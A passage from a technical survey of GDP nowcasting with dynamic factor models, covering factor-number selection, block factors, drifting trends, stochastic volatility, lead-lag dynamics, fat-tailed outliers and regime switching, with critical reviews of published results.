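Accuracy first improves with the number of factors and then declines. In most countries, using too few factors reduced accuracy more than using too many, although in Belgium ten factors did slightly worse than one. Extra factors probably did little harm because the model shrinks loadings towards zero unless the data support them.

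Austria shows the problem with using a single factor. The one-factor model estimated regional growth paths that were scaled copies of one another, and many of the published figures lay far from these paths. The model treated these gaps as measurement error. Its uncertainty bands excluded that error and were narrower than those of the five-factor model, even though the five-factor model fitted the regions better.

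Barbaglia and colleagues suggest setting the number of factors to the natural logarithm of the number of regions, rounded up. They say this usually comes very close to the best choice, but it fails for Spain, which has fewer than 20 regions. The rule gives Spain three factors, with a ratio of 1.11, compared with 0.95 for seven factors. The results for the "best" numbers of factors are also optimistic, because they chose and evaluated those numbers on the same six years. They did no significance tests because six years are too few.

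A national nowcaster targets only GDP, so a model can describe employment or prices badly as long as it gives their news the right weight. The regional results show that one factor can describe a panel poorly, but such a model may still nowcast GDP well.

### Choosing the number by fit to the panel

The same distinction limits the usual statistical criteria. The best known comes from *Determining the Number of Factors in Approximate Factor Models* (2002), by Jushan Bai and Serena Ng. For each number of factors k, the forecaster extracts k principal components from N standardised series over T months and computes V(k), the average squared residual across all series and months. The criterion then selects the k with the lowest value of

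IC(k) = ln V(k) + k × (N + T)/(NT) × ln(NT/(N + T))

V(k) falls with every added factor, even a meaningless one, so the second term adds a fixed penalty per factor. Each factor requires estimating N loadings and T monthly values from NT data points, so the fraction (N + T)/(NT) is the number of estimates per data point. As the panel grows, the logarithm makes the penalty shrink more slowly than the improvement in fit from a factor that captures only noise. In a large enough panel, the criterion therefore selects the true number of factors, if the idiosyncratic components are only weakly correlated.

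With 30 series and 240 months, the penalty is 0.0375 × 3.28 = 0.123 per factor, so an extra factor must lower the average squared residual by at least 11.6% to be worth including. With 150 series, the penalty is 0.049 and the required reduction is 4.8%. If the series were independent noise, their first principal component would still account for about 6% of the variance with 30 series and about 2% with 150. The penalty is about twice what is needed to reject such a factor. Shared noise reduces this margin, because a movement common to several measures of factory output can look like a factor.

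Bai and Ng proposed several versions of the penalty for adding factors. With 150 series and 240 months of data, the three most common versions require each added factor to reduce the unexplained variance by at least 3.3% to 5.3%, depending on the version. These differences matter when the later factors all explain similarly small amounts. Other criteria differ by more, as they did on the US data of Miranda and colleagues.

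V(k) also gives every series the same weight, which is a problem for forecasting GDP. Take a panel of 30 series with equal residual variances after the first factor. A price factor that explains half of what remains in ten price series lowers V by 17%, so the criterion includes it. A labour factor that explains half of what remains in three employment series lowers V by 5%, so the criterion leaves it out. If GDP depends on the labour factor and not on the price factor, both choices are wrong. With 80 quarters of data, a factor needs to explain only about 1/80 of the error variance in the GDP equation to be worth including.

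Hindrayanto, Koopman and de Winter (2014), in *Nowcasting and Forecasting Economic Growth in the Euro Area using Principal Components*, show that real panels have this kind of structure. Their panel had 52 monthly series, with 15 on production and sales, nine on prices, 14 financial and monetary, and 14 from surveys. In the euro-area data, the first component was strongly correlated with a broad range of series other than prices. The second and third mostly followed prices, and the fourth followed interest rates and exchange rates. A forecaster who adds components in order of the variance they explain would therefore include both price components before the financial one. They cite earlier studies in which information criteria led to worse forecasting models, and they averaged the forecasts from models with one to four factors instead of choosing a number.

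### Factors for blocks of series

The forecaster can also decide in advance which groups of series deserve a factor. In a block model, every series loads on a global factor, and the series in each group also load on a factor of their own. A simple version has a global factor g, a survey factor s and a labour factor l:

survey = λg + γs + e

employment series = λg + γl + e

GDP growth = λg + e

Each series has its own λ and γ. Loadings not shown are fixed at zero. If the surveys all exceed their forecasts and the other series do not, the Kalman filter assigns much of the surprise to the survey factor s, and the GDP nowcast rises by less than it would without s, as in the right-hand column of the numerical example above. If employment and output then also exceed their forecasts, the filter raises g.

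Setting some loadings to zero also reduces the number of parameters. Thirty series with four unrestricted factors need 120 loadings, but only 60 if each series loads on the global factor and one of three block factors. The forecaster can name the factors after their blocks, but has to infer the meaning of a principal component from its correlations.

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York began publishing nowcasts from a model of this kind in April 2016. *Macroeconomic Nowcasting and Forecasting with Big Data* (Bok, Caratelli and colleagues, 2018) is the standard reference for it. The model had a global factor for all series, a "soft" factor for surveys, a "real" factor and a labour factor. Almuzara and colleagues write that the soft factor captures "local correlations in survey data", which a one-factor model wrongly assumes do not exist. In the 2023 version, they replaced the real factor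 with a nominal one, for prices and for series measured in current dollars.

The accuracy comparison between the two versions cannot show how much the blocks contribute, because the versions also differ in their trends, volatility, estimation method and sample length. Fixing loadings at zero also discards useful information when the zeros are wrong. For example, if consumer confidence contains information about spending that the global factor misses, the simple model above cannot use it to nowcast GDP.

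Blocks can also be defined by geography. In their survey, Cascaldi-Garcia and colleagues describe a euro-area model with one factor each for Germany, France, Italy and the area as a whole, in which each series loads only on the factor of its own economy. The model is meant to follow the data as market participants do, by tracking both the aggregate and the largest countries. They also note that most nowcasting applications have been accurate with a single factor, and that forecasters have used more complicated models because of the nature of their data or the problem, or to understand how groups of series relate to GDP. A block model can therefore be useful for explaining a nowcast even if it is no more accurate.

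### One to four factors in six economies

Hindrayanto and colleagues also report accuracy separately for each number of factors, for the euro area and its five largest economies from 1992 to 2012. Their most accurate model is a "collapsed" factor model, which first reduces the panel to a few principal components and then models only those components and GDP together. Extra factors therefore add few parameters. By their formula, the model has eight parameters with one factor and 20 with four.

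The table shows its mean squared error divided by that of an autoregression of GDP growth. A backcast is an estimate for the quarter that has just ended, made before the official release.

| Economy | Nowcast, 1 factor | Nowcast, 4 factors | Backcast, 1 factor | Backcast, 4 factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euro area | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.43 |
| Germany | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| France | 0.98 | 0.78 | 0.97 | 0.77 |
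| Italy | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Spain | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| Netherlands | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Average | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.62 |

For the current quarter, using four factors improved accuracy in France and Spain, made little difference in the Netherlands and reduced accuracy elsewhere. In Germany, it removed almost all of the model's advantage over the autoregression. For the quarter just ended, using four factors improved accuracy everywhere except Germany. Lombardi and Maier found the same pattern for the euro area in 2008 and 2009.

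The effect of extra factors also depended on how the model used them. A more conventional dynamic factor model did about equally well with one and four factors, on average across the six economies. But a regression of GDP growth on its own past and on lagged principal components did better with one factor than with four in all six economies, for both nowcasts and backcasts. On average, going from one factor to four raised the relative error of its nowcasts from 0.81 to 0.95. Each factor in such a regression usually adds two coefficients that the forecaster has to estimate from quarterly data, so extra factors hurt accuracy more than they do in the dynamic factor model.

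The test used revised data downloaded in March 2013. The authors also ran significance tests, but say these did not distinguish between the models in practice, so small differences in the table carry little weight. Even the larger differences, such as those for Germany and France, point in opposite directions.

### A search over 360 Dutch specifications

The most systematic recent evidence for several factors comes from van Rooijen, van Dijk and de Winter (2025), three economists at the Dutch central bank. In *Designing a Nowcasting Model for GDP Growth*, they estimated 360 versions of a dynamic factor model for the Netherlands, varying the number of factors and lags, the size and type of the data set, the treatment of outliers and the transformation of survey data. For each quarter from Q3 2013 to Q3 2023, every model produced eight monthly estimates of growth, three before the quarter began,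 three during it and two after it. They re-estimated the models each month on the latest ten years of data.

To separate the effects of the choices, they pooled the errors of all the models and ran a regression:

ln(error²) = constant + β₁D₁ + β₂D₂ + … + year effect + residual

Each D is a dummy variable that equals 1 if a model has a given feature, such as three factors, and 0 otherwise. The percentage effect of a feature on the squared error is 100 × (exp(β) − 1). For example, a coefficient of −0.19 means that the squared error is about 17% smaller than the base model's, holding the other features fixed. The year effects control for some years being harder to nowcast than others.

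Models with three factors and one lag did best. Extra factors reduced squared errors by up to 17% for backcasts, equivalent to an absolute error about 9% smaller, and by less for nowcasts. A fourth factor added very little, consistent with the Bai-Ng criterion on these data, and a second lag was unnecessary.

Most of the gain came after the start of the pandemic. Through the end of 2019, only the third factor had a significant effect of more than 5%, and only for backcasts. The authors conclude that the economy's dynamics have become more complicated since COVID. Another possibility is that the extra factors isolated the extreme months of 2020, which stayed in the ten-year estimation window until the end of the test. They would then serve much the same purpose as the New York Fed's separate pandemic factor.

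Adding more data did not have the same effect as adding more factors. The small data set, with 24 monthly series, did as well as the medium one with 67, and the large one with 129 was about 3% worse. Including surveys greatly improved accuracy, both before the pandemic and with its worst quarters left out. Some choices unrelated to the factors mattered more than how many there were. For instance, leaving outliers uncorrected made forecasts from before the quarter began 37% less accurate, in an evaluation that excluded the first three quarters of 2020. The final model has three factors, one lag and the medium data set, which the authors preferred to the small one because it helps to explain the nowcasts to policymakers.

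The paper is inconsistent about two details. It reports 123,192 forecast errors in its introduction and 167,076 in its methods section. Neither number is a multiple of 360, and 360 models with eight estimates for each of 41 quarters would give 118,080. The base model has one factor and one lag in the main text, but two lags in a footnote. This makes the estimated effect of lags harder to interpret, but matters less for the effect of factors. Whatever the correct count, all the errors are measured against only 41 GDP figures. Models that use similar data tend to miss the same quarters, so the errors contain far less information than their number suggests.

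The logarithm in the regression also affects how accuracy is measured. The authors chose squared errors because large errors are especially harmful to a central bank, but ln(error²) is twice the logarithm of the absolute error, so the extra weight on large errors disappears. Suppose one model's errors in two quarters are 0.1 and 4 points, and another's are 0.05 and 5. The second model is 37.5% better by the regression's measure, although its mean squared error is 12.5 instead of 8.0. A 17% gain on this scale therefore doesn't necessarily mean a lower RMSE.

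van Rooijen and colleagues then compared the RMSE of their chosen model with other forecasts. Over the whole period, an autoregression had errors 20% larger for backcasts and 4 to 19% larger for nowcasts, while another dynamic factor model was about as accurate as theirs. They had selected the winning model by its errors in 2013 to 2023 and benchmarked it on the same years, which favours it. A forecaster who had made the same selection at the end of 2019 would have seen little reason to use three factors, except for backcasts. The comparison also includes no one-factor version of the final model, so it cannot show how much the extra factors contributed to the lower RMSE.

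The authors used the January 2024 vintage of the indicators because earlier vintages were not available. They report that using the first GDP release as the target did not change the results of the benchmark comparison, but the models still had the advantage of revised indicators. They argue that revisions to many series largely cancel out in a factor.

A more demanding benchmark was the average of the quarterly GDP forecasts that the firm Consensus Economics collects from private-sector analysts. The table shows this average's RMSE divided by the model's, so a figure above 1 means that the model was more accurate.

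| Estimate | All quarters | Up to 2019 | Without the first three quarters of 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current quarter, month 1 | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.92 |
| Current quarter, month 2 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Current quarter, month 3 | 0.67 | 1.27 | 1.43 |
| Previous quarter, month 1 | 0.68 | 1.33 | 1.48 |
| Previous quarter, month 2 | 0.68 | 1.35 | 1.49 |

Outside the pandemic, the model was clearly better from the third month of the quarter onwards. Part of its lead in the last two rows comes from newer data, because the model updates every month and the analysts answer only once a quarter, in the third month. The third-month comparison is fairer, and it shows that the analysts' errors were 27% larger than the model's before the pandemic. With the first three quarters of 2020 included, the analysts were more accurate at every stage. They could take lockdowns into account before the monthly indicators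 showed the effects, which the three-factor model could not do. The model's outlier correction had also trimmed the extreme values from its data.

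## The case for drifting trends, changing volatility, lead-lag dynamics and fat tails

A model with several factors can still assume that average growth never changes, that shocks always have the same typical size and that every series responds to a factor in the same month. Antolin-Diaz, Drechsel and Petrella (2023), in *Advances in Nowcasting Economic Activity*, argue that these assumptions are false in ways that make nowcasts worse, and that one factor is enough once a model relaxes them. The journal version, *Advances in nowcasting economic activity* (2024), keeps this position. Their US model uses 29 series on real activity, ten of them surveys, and leaves out prices and financial variables. For series i in month t,

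growthᵢₜ = cᵢₜ + λᵢ₀fₜ + λᵢ₁fₜ₋₁ + eᵢₜ + (oᵢₜ − oᵢₜ₋₁)

The basic model has a constant c, the term λᵢ₀fₜ and the idiosyncratic component e. The extended model lets c drift for some series, lets each series also respond to last month's factor, and adds o, a one-off disturbance to the level of the series. It also lets the variances of the shocks to f and e change over time. The estimation shrinks most of these additions towards the basic model, so they matter only if the data support them.

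### A drifting trend

In the basic model, the nowcast of GDP growth equals the historical average whenever the factor is zero. Suppose growth averaged 3.25% a year for 40 years and then 2% for ten. The average over all 50 years is 3%, so the nowcast would be one percentage point too high. That bias would add 1.0 to the mean squared error, while the full model's total mean squared error just before the first GDP release was 2.2. The actual bias is probably smaller, because when other series also slow down, the factor stays below zero for years and accounts for part of the slowdown.

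The model corrects this by adding a trend a to the constant:

cₜ = c + aₜ, where aₜ = aₜ₋₁ + vₜ

Only GDP, gross domestic income (the same output measured through incomes) and consumption have this trend. The variance of the quarterly steps v determines how quickly the trend can move. If that variance is one thousandth of the variance of the noise in quarterly growth, the Kalman filter moves its estimate of the trend by about 3% of each surprise. The estimate then takes about 22 quarters to close half of a gap with the true trend.

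If average growth had never changed, using this slowly drifting estimate instead of a 50-year average would add only about 1% of the noise variance to the expected squared error. With a noise standard deviation of two percentage points, this is 0.04, compared with up to 1.0 from the bias in the example.

Antolin-Diaz and colleagues first proposed this trend in a 2017 paper on the slowdown in US growth. In the newer estimates, long-run growth declines gradually from about 2000, mostly before the financial crisis, and ends just above 2%. The basic model missed this decline, and its nowcasts were persistently too high after about 2010. The trend matters even more at longer horizons, where the factor has returned to zero. For 2010 to 2018, the full model's two-year-ahead forecasts were too high by 0.37 points on average. The median forecast in the Philadelphia Fed's Survey of Professional Forecasters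 was too high by 0.58, and the forecasts of the Fed's policy committee by 1.04.

### Changing volatility

The variances of the shocks follow random walks in logarithms, which keeps them positive:

log σₜ = log σₜ₋₁ + wₜ

The factor has one such σ and each idiosyncratic component has its own. Letting volatility change mainly affects the probability bands. Suppose a nowcast's errors have a standard deviation of 1.5 points in nine quarters out of ten and 5 points in the tenth. A model with constant volatility uses a standard deviation of about 2.1 points for every quarter. Its 68% band should miss 32% of outcomes, but it misses 16% in calm quarters, 67% in turbulent ones and 21% overall.

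Growth should fall outside a 68% band in about 32% of quarters. From 2000 to 2019, it fell outside the basic model's band in 17 of 80 quarters (21%) and outside the full model's in 27 (34%). A formal test rejected the basic model's density forecasts at the 5% level but not the full model's.

In the same example, a forecaster who knew which quarters were turbulent could raise the average log score by 0.23 without changing any of the point nowcasts. The density forecasts would then give the actual outcomes a probability density about 26% higher on (geometric) average. A model can therefore improve its log score a lot without improving its RMSE.

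Volatility also affects the nowcast through the Kalman gain. In the earlier example, industrial production in January beat its forecast by 0.70 points, which raised the nowcast of quarterly growth by 0.28 points. If the standard deviation of the factor's shocks doubled, the gain would rise from 0.27 to 0.40 and the revision to 0.42 points. The model therefore responds more strongly to news when the economy is more volatile. Unlike in a model with constant variances, a release can even increase uncertainty about the factor, because a big surprise can raise the estimate of its volatility.

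In 2016, Massimiliano Marcellino, Mario Porqueddu and Fabrizio Venditti added changing volatility to a factor model of euro-area GDP that used monthly and quarterly data. They found that it improved density forecasts. Antolin-Diaz and colleagues credit them with introducing changing volatility into factor models, but Marco Del Negro and Christopher Otrok had already used it in a 2008 model of international business cycles.

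### Lead-lag dynamics

If series respond only to this month's factor, the effects of a common shock follow the same pattern over time in every series and differ only in size. Letting them also respond to last month's factor allows the pattern to differ between series. The table shows how three invented series respond to a shock that raises the factor by 1, after which the factor shrinks by 10% a month.

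| Series | λ₀ | λ₁ | Month 0 | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production growth | 1 | −0.4 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| Car sales growth | 2 | −2 | 2.00 | −0.20 | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Business survey | 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.45 | 1.31 | 1.17 |

Without the lag, all three would follow the path 1, 0.90, 0.81, 0.73, multiplied by a constant.

The estimated model contains all three response shapes. GDP, industrial production and consumption respond most in the month of the shock and then fade. Growth in car sales, housing starts and new home sales jumps, then turns negative a few months later, as buyers catch up on purchases and then buy less. The responses of business surveys build up before they fade.

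The basic model can fit only one pattern, and it ends up fitting that of the surveys, which are persistent and closely correlated with the business cycle. It gives the car and housing series loadings close to zero, because their growth mostly moves at different times from the factor. Antolin-Diaz and colleagues found that the basic model's factor lagged GDP growth, with the highest correlation at a lag of two months. In the full model, the correlation was highest in the same month.

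This changes which releases matter. The table shows the median effect of a one-standard-deviation surprise on the GDP nowcast. "Hard" indicators measure activity directly, such as retail sales or employment.

| Model | Hard indicators | Surveys |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0.04 | 0.30 |
| Full | 0.16 | 0.24 |

Earlier studies attributed the large weight of surveys to their early publication. The full model has the same publication delays, so early publication can't be the whole explanation. But these figures compare a model without lags or outliers with one that has both, so they measure the combined effect of lags and outliers.

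The idea had been around for some time. In a presentation also titled *Advances in Nowcasting Economic Activity*, Antolín-Díaz, Drechsel and Petrella (2018) credit Maximo Camacho and Gabriel Perez-Quiros with noticing in 2010 that surveys match GDP growth over several months better than growth in a single month. In 2016, Antonello D'Agostino, Domenico Giannone, Michele Lenza and Michele Modugno built lags into a six-series model and found that its probability nowcasts were well calibrated and close to the consensus of professional forecasters.

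### One factor with a lag, or two factors

Lead-lag dynamics compete with the several factors of the previous section. Call this month's factor F¹ₜ = fₜ and last month's factor F²ₜ = fₜ₋₁. A series that responds to f in both months then responds to two factors in the same month, and these factors follow

F¹ₜ = φ₁F¹ₜ₋₁ + φ₂F²ₜ₋₁ + uₜ

F²ₜ = F¹ₜ₋₁

A model with one factor and its lag is therefore a two-factor model with one new shock each month instead of the usual two.

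Antolin-Diaz and colleagues checked which version fits better by estimating a two-factor model without the restriction and examining the covariance matrix of its two shocks. The matrix's eigenvalues measure how much the shocks vary along two perpendicular directions. The larger eigenvalue would make up 100% of their sum if there were only one true shock, and 50% if there were two independent shocks of equal size.

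The most likely share in the US data was about 75%. This does not by itself refute the one-shock model, because estimation error makes the smaller eigenvalue positive even when its true value is zero. The paper therefore estimated the same two-factor model on data simulated from a model with one factor and a lag. The share was lower than in the actual data, so the paper concluded that the data favour one factor with a lag.

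The comparison shows that one shock could have produced the 75%, but it does not rule out two, because the paper reports no simulation with two true factors. The result also applies only to a panel of real activity. In the euro-area panel of Hindrayanto and colleagues, the components after the first mostly followed prices, interest rates and exchange rates, which the US model excludes.

The single factor with a lag also saves few parameters compared with two factors. Both need two loadings for each of the 29 series, so the only savings are in the equations for the factors and their shocks. The forecast test does not include a version with two unrestricted factors and otherwise the same features, so it cannot show which approach nowcasts better.

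### Fat tails

Strikes, storms and tax changes can cause large moves in one series that are a poor guide to the economy as a whole. They usually affect the level of the series only briefly. If a strike cuts car output by 10% for one month, growth is −10% in that month and +11% in the next. The outlier o therefore enters the equation for growth with a plus sign in one month and a minus sign in the next.

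The outliers follow Student's t distribution, which has fatter tails than the normal distribution. A t-distributed shock is equivalent to a normal shock whose variance is itself random, so an extreme value suggests that the variance was high in that month. For a surprise of size s, the Kalman gain becomes

K = Pλ / (λ²P + R + ψσ²), where ψ = (s²/σ² + ν) / (ν + 1)

As before, P is the variance of the factor forecast and R is the variance of the ordinary idiosyncratic shock. σ² sets the typical size of outliers, and ν is the degrees of freedom, with a lower ν meaning fatter tails. The term ψ grows with the square of the surprise, so a larger surprise gets a smaller weight.

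In the January example, the basic model has P = 0.08, λ = 2.10 and R = 0.26, and the model with outliers has ν = 8, σ² = 0.09 and R = 0.18. For a surprise close to zero, ψσ² is 0.08, so both models have the same gain of 0.27. The table shows the revision to the nowcast of quarterly GDP growth under each model, in percentage points, for three surprises in industrial production.

| Surprise | Basic model | With outliers |
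|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| 2.1 | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| 7.0 | 2.84 | 0.29 |

The models barely differ for the small surprise. For a surprise ten times as large, the basic model revises growth ten times as much, equivalent to more than 11 points at an annual rate. The model with outliers revises growth by about as much as it did after the small surprise. Its revision is largest for a surprise of about 2.3 points, or three standard deviations. The revision shrinks for larger surprises but never reaches zero, whereas it would be zero if the forecaster deleted the observation.

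The outlier component also corrects a problem with changing volatility. Because volatility follows a random walk, a model without outliers treats a strike as a lasting increase in noise and gives the series too little weight for many months after the strike ends. Lead-lag dynamics also make outliers more important, because they raise the weight of hard indicators, which have the most extreme one-off movements.

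The model can treat the first sign of a real collapse as an outlier. When many series fall together, however, it raises its estimate of the factor's volatility and gives the news more weight. Spring 2020 tested both mechanisms. On 15 June, the full model treated much of April's fall in retail sales as a one-off and forecast a strong rebound in May. A version without the outlier component forecast a smaller rebound with a very wide uncertainty band, and its forecast was worse.

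The 2020 GDP nowcasts were less successful. Antolin-Diaz and colleagues report that mid-quarter nowcasts understated both the collapse in the second quarter and the rebound in the third. The model placed much of the recovery in May and June, but most of it appeared in GDP from July onwards.

### The test on US vintages

The main test runs from 2000 to 2019. The authors re-estimated the model for every day a series was published or revised, about 15 times a month, using only the data available on that day. This required about 3,600 vintages of the data. They also redid the seasonal adjustment of the surveys with the data available at the time. Each estimation took half an hour on a fast desktop computer, so they ran up to 2,500 at once on rented servers.

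They compared the full model with a basic model and with their 2017 model, which has only the trend and changing volatility. Both used the same data. The New York Fed's nowcasts come from the version of its model used before the 2023 rebuild. The table shows RMSEs against the third GDP estimate, in percentage points at an annual rate.

| Date of the nowcast | Full model | Trend and volatility only | Basic model | New York Fed |
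|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the quarter | 2.14 | 2.42 | 2.57 | 2.36 |
| Middle of the quarter | 1.66 | 2.03 | 2.09 | 1.98 |
| End of the quarter | 1.48 | 1.83 | 1.98 | 1.67 |
| 30 days later | 1.48 | 1.79 | 1.96 | 1.60 |

In the middle of the quarter, the full model's RMSE was significantly lower than both the basic model's (by 21%, p = 0.00) and the New York Fed's (by 16%, p = 0.02). Thirty days after the quarter, just before the first GDP release, the lead over the New York Fed was down to 0.12 points and no longer significant (p = 0.13). These p-values come from one-sided tests of whether the full model was better. Two-sided tests would roughly double them.

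The density forecasts improved as well. The least negative log score in each row is the best.

| Date of the nowcast | Full model | Trend and volatility only | Basic model | New York Fed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of the quarter | −1.89 | −2.07 | −2.18 | −2.08 |
| 30 days later | −1.80 | −1.95 | −2.13 | −1.87 |

The mid-quarter lead of 0.29 over the basic model means that the full model gave the actual outcomes a probability density about a third higher on average. The New York Fed's older model did not produce density forecasts, so the authors constructed them from the model's past forecast errors.

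The p-values published with the log scores are not reliable, and the scores themselves are more informative. At 180 days before the end of the quarter, the full model and the model with only trend and volatility both score −2.16, but the table gives a p-value of 0.00 for the difference. According to the text, the basic model was not significantly worse at the two longest horizons, but the p-values in the table are 0.00 and 0.01.

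Antolin-Diaz and colleagues also checked whether the model overreacted to news. If a nowcast uses information efficiently, one revision should not help predict the next. They regressed each revision on the previous one, from the start of the quarter to 30 days after its end.

| Model | Coefficient | Variance of revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Full | −0.002 | 0.052 |
| Trend and volatility only | −0.201 | 0.085 |
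| Basic | −0.127 | 0.063 |

A coefficient of −0.2 means that after an upward revision of half a point, the next revision is on average 0.1 points downward. The full model's revisions show no such pattern. Adding only the trend and changing volatility made the nowcasts more accurate but less stable than the basic model's. This instability fits the argument that changing volatility works poorly unless outliers are modelled separately.

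### Separating the four features

These comparisons do not isolate the effect of any single feature. The model with trend and volatility adds both to the basic model at once, and the full model then adds lags and outliers together. In the middle of the quarter, the trend and volatility lowered the RMSE by only 3%, and the lags and outliers lowered it by another 18%. The New York Fed's model also differs in its data, factors and estimation, so its column can't be used to measure the effect of individual features.

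In an appendix, the authors add lags and outliers separately but show the results only in graphs. They published rounded figures for each step from an earlier run of the test, which gave nearly identical results for the full model. Those figures also cover an autoregression of GDP growth.

| Model | RMSE, 30 days before the quarter's end | RMSE, end of quarter | Log score, end of quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
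| Autoregression | 2.1 | 2.1 | −2.34 |
| Basic factor model | 2.1 | 2.0 | −2.14 |
| + trend and volatility | 1.9 | 1.8 | −1.98 |
| + lags | 1.7 | 1.5 | −1.83 |
| + outliers | 1.7 | 1.5 | −1.81 |

The lags produced the largest improvement in point nowcasts at the end of the quarter. Trend and volatility contributed about as much as lags to the density forecasts. Adding outliers to the model made almost no difference to either measure, although the authors note that it made the daily nowcasts less noisy. Outliers were added last, after the lags had raised the weight of hard indicators, so their contribution might differ in another order. The trend and changing volatility were always added together, so the test cannot separate their effects. The trend probably accounts for most of their effect on the point nowcasts, because it corrects a bias in the level, and changing volatility probably accounts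 for most of their effect on the bands.

Part of the full model's large lead over the basic factor model reflects how poor this basic model was. A month before the end of the quarter, the basic model was no more accurate than the autoregression, even though it used 28 other series. The full model's lead over the autoregression was only borderline significant at that point (p = 0.10) and became clearer by the end of the quarter (p = 0.04). A basic model with a shorter sample or a different panel might have been harder to beat.

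Antolín-Díaz and colleagues had already added the features one by one in 2018, in a test covering the G7 countries up to 2015. They summarised the US results in the same way, as a gain from trend and volatility and a substantial further gain from lags. The model's design was therefore largely settled before the last four years of the later test, but not before the slowdown of the 2000s, which the drifting trend was meant to capture.

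The presentation also includes results for 12 US monthly indicators, of which only payroll employment was forecast clearly better. Relative to the basic model, the RMSE of the payroll forecast fell by 5% with trend and volatility, by 12% with lags added and by 17% with outliers added as well. For the other 11 series, no version changed the RMSE by more than 2%.

The effect of outliers is clearer in the density forecasts of these indicators. For retail sales, adding changing volatility without outliers lowered the log score to 2.56 below the basic model's, and then adding lags and outliers raised it to 0.90 above. The log score falls steeply when an outcome lands far outside a narrow forecast band, and fat tails limit this loss. But for personal income, adding outliers lowered the score from 1.0 above the basic model's to 0.36 below it.

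### Comparison with professional forecasters

Professional forecasters can use news that has not yet appeared in any monthly series. Antolin-Diaz and colleagues compared their model with 40 participants in the Survey of Professional Forecasters who had answered in at least half of the quarters, using only the quarters in which each person took part. The model was more accurate than 80% of them, and about as accurate as the survey's median forecast.

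They also compared it with the Greenbook, the forecast Federal Reserve staff prepare before each policy meeting. For meetings early in the quarter, typically 66 days before its end, the model's RMSE was 1.99 and the staff's was 1.88, an insignificant difference (p = 0.23). For meetings about 18 days before the end, the figures were 1.82 and 1.55, a significant difference. The staff's forecasts therefore improved more than the model's as information arrived during the quarter, even though the model had all the published data.

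### Drifting loadings

The full model keeps the loadings constant, so GDP always responds to the factor in the same way. A model can also let them drift:

λᵢₜ = λᵢ,ₜ₋₁ + zᵢₜ

Del Negro and Otrok let the loadings drift in their 2008 model, which they estimated on output growth in 19 countries. They found that volatility had declined in most of the countries, at different times and for different reasons. They also found some evidence that the business cycles of the G7 had become less synchronised. They wanted to measure how business cycles had changed, not to nowcast GDP, so their results do not show whether drifting loadings improve nowcasts.

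In 2009, James Stock and Mark Watson studied how a possible break in 1984 affected forecasting, using 144 quarterly US series. The relationship between many series and the factors had changed, but principal components from the whole sample still estimated the factors well. The best forecasts often combined full-sample factors with forecasting equations that could change after 1984.

Changes in loadings do more harm in the equation for GDP than in the rest of the panel. If 30 loadings drift independently, the resulting errors in the factor partly cancel, as idiosyncratic noise does, but nothing offsets an error in GDP's own loading. That error is also the hardest to detect. If GDP's loading rises from 1 to 1.3, growth changes by only 0.06 points when the factor is at 0.2, but by 0.9 points when it is at −3. Calm quarters therefore provide almost no information about the loading, and estimates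 of a drifting loading depend mostly on a few recessions.

Letting volatility change can partly substitute for letting loadings change. Antolin-Diaz and colleagues point out that when a series becomes noisier, it loses weight in the estimate of the factor even if its loading stays the same. But this does not help if GDP itself has become more or less sensitive to the factor.

### A weekly index for Ecuador

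The same features also appear in indices of current activity, where researchers often judge them by how well they fit past data. In *Tracking the economy at high frequency*, Bajaña-Villagómez, García-Albán and colleagues (2025) built a weekly index for Ecuador, where the first GDP figure comes out about 105 days after the quarter ends. They used 17 official series from 2004 to 2024: four quarterly, five monthly and eight weekly. They divided every month into four weeks so that all months had the same number.

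They estimated eight versions of a one-factor model, with and without lags and with four treatments of volatility. They compared the versions by the deviance information criterion (DIC), which adds a measure of poor fit to an estimate of the effective number of parameters. A lower DIC is better.

| Changing volatility in | Without lags | With lags |
|---|---|---|
| Factor and idiosyncratic components | 12,223 | 12,301 |
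| Idiosyncratic components only | 13,453 | 13,536 |
| Factor only | 14,418 | 14,026 |
| Neither | 15,282 | 15,147 |

Allowing volatility to change over time improved the fit considerably. Adding lags improved it only when the idiosyncratic components had constant volatility, and the most complex version was not the best.

Bajaña-Villagómez and colleagues chose the version with lags and changing volatility only in the factor, although all four versions with changing idiosyncratic volatility have a lower DIC. Its DIC is the lowest of the other four.

 

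The version without changing idiosyncratic volatility was preferred because its index looked more plausible. In the versions with changing idiosyncratic volatility, the 2020 contraction appeared no deeper than earlier recessions, because they treated much of the collapse as noise in the individual series. This improved the fit to the panel but left less for the common factor to explain.

The study concludes that complexity is "rewarded in terms of statistical fit", but its measure of fit, the DIC, may overstate the reward. The DIC was computed as if the estimated factor and volatilities were known, and Joshua Chan and Angelia Grant found in 2016 that this form of it tends to favour overfitted models. The study also contains no forecast test, so it offers no evidence that any of the eight versions would have nowcast Ecuador's GDP more accurately than the others.

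## The case for regime switching between expansion and recession

A drifting trend or variance moves a little each month. Economists who favour regime switching think recessions begin more abruptly, when the economy jumps to a state in which the factor has a different average. A linear model's forecasts always return to a single average. Camacho, Perez-Quiros and Poncela, in *Markov-switching dynamic factor models in real time*, estimated that a US activity factor averages 0.32 in expansions and −2.00 in recessions. Because recessions are rarer, the overall average is about 0.05. A forecast that returns to 0.05 is slightly too low in an expansion and far too high in a recession.

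Francis Diebold and Glenn Rudebusch proposed combining a factor model with regime switching in 1996. Two years later, Marcelle Chauvet estimated such a model by maximum likelihood, and Kim and Nelson did so with Bayesian methods. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis still publishes monthly recession probabilities from Chauvet's model, and *Regime-Switching Models for Disaggregated Data* (2026) uses them as its benchmark.

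### A factor with two averages

The equation for the factor becomes

fₜ = μ(sₜ) + φfₜ₋₁ + uₜ

where the state s is 0 in an expansion and 1 in a recession, and μ is lower in a recession. Nobody observes the state. The series depend on the factor as in the basic model. Camacho and colleagues set φ to zero, so μ is simply the factor's average in each state, and all of the factor's persistence comes from the states.

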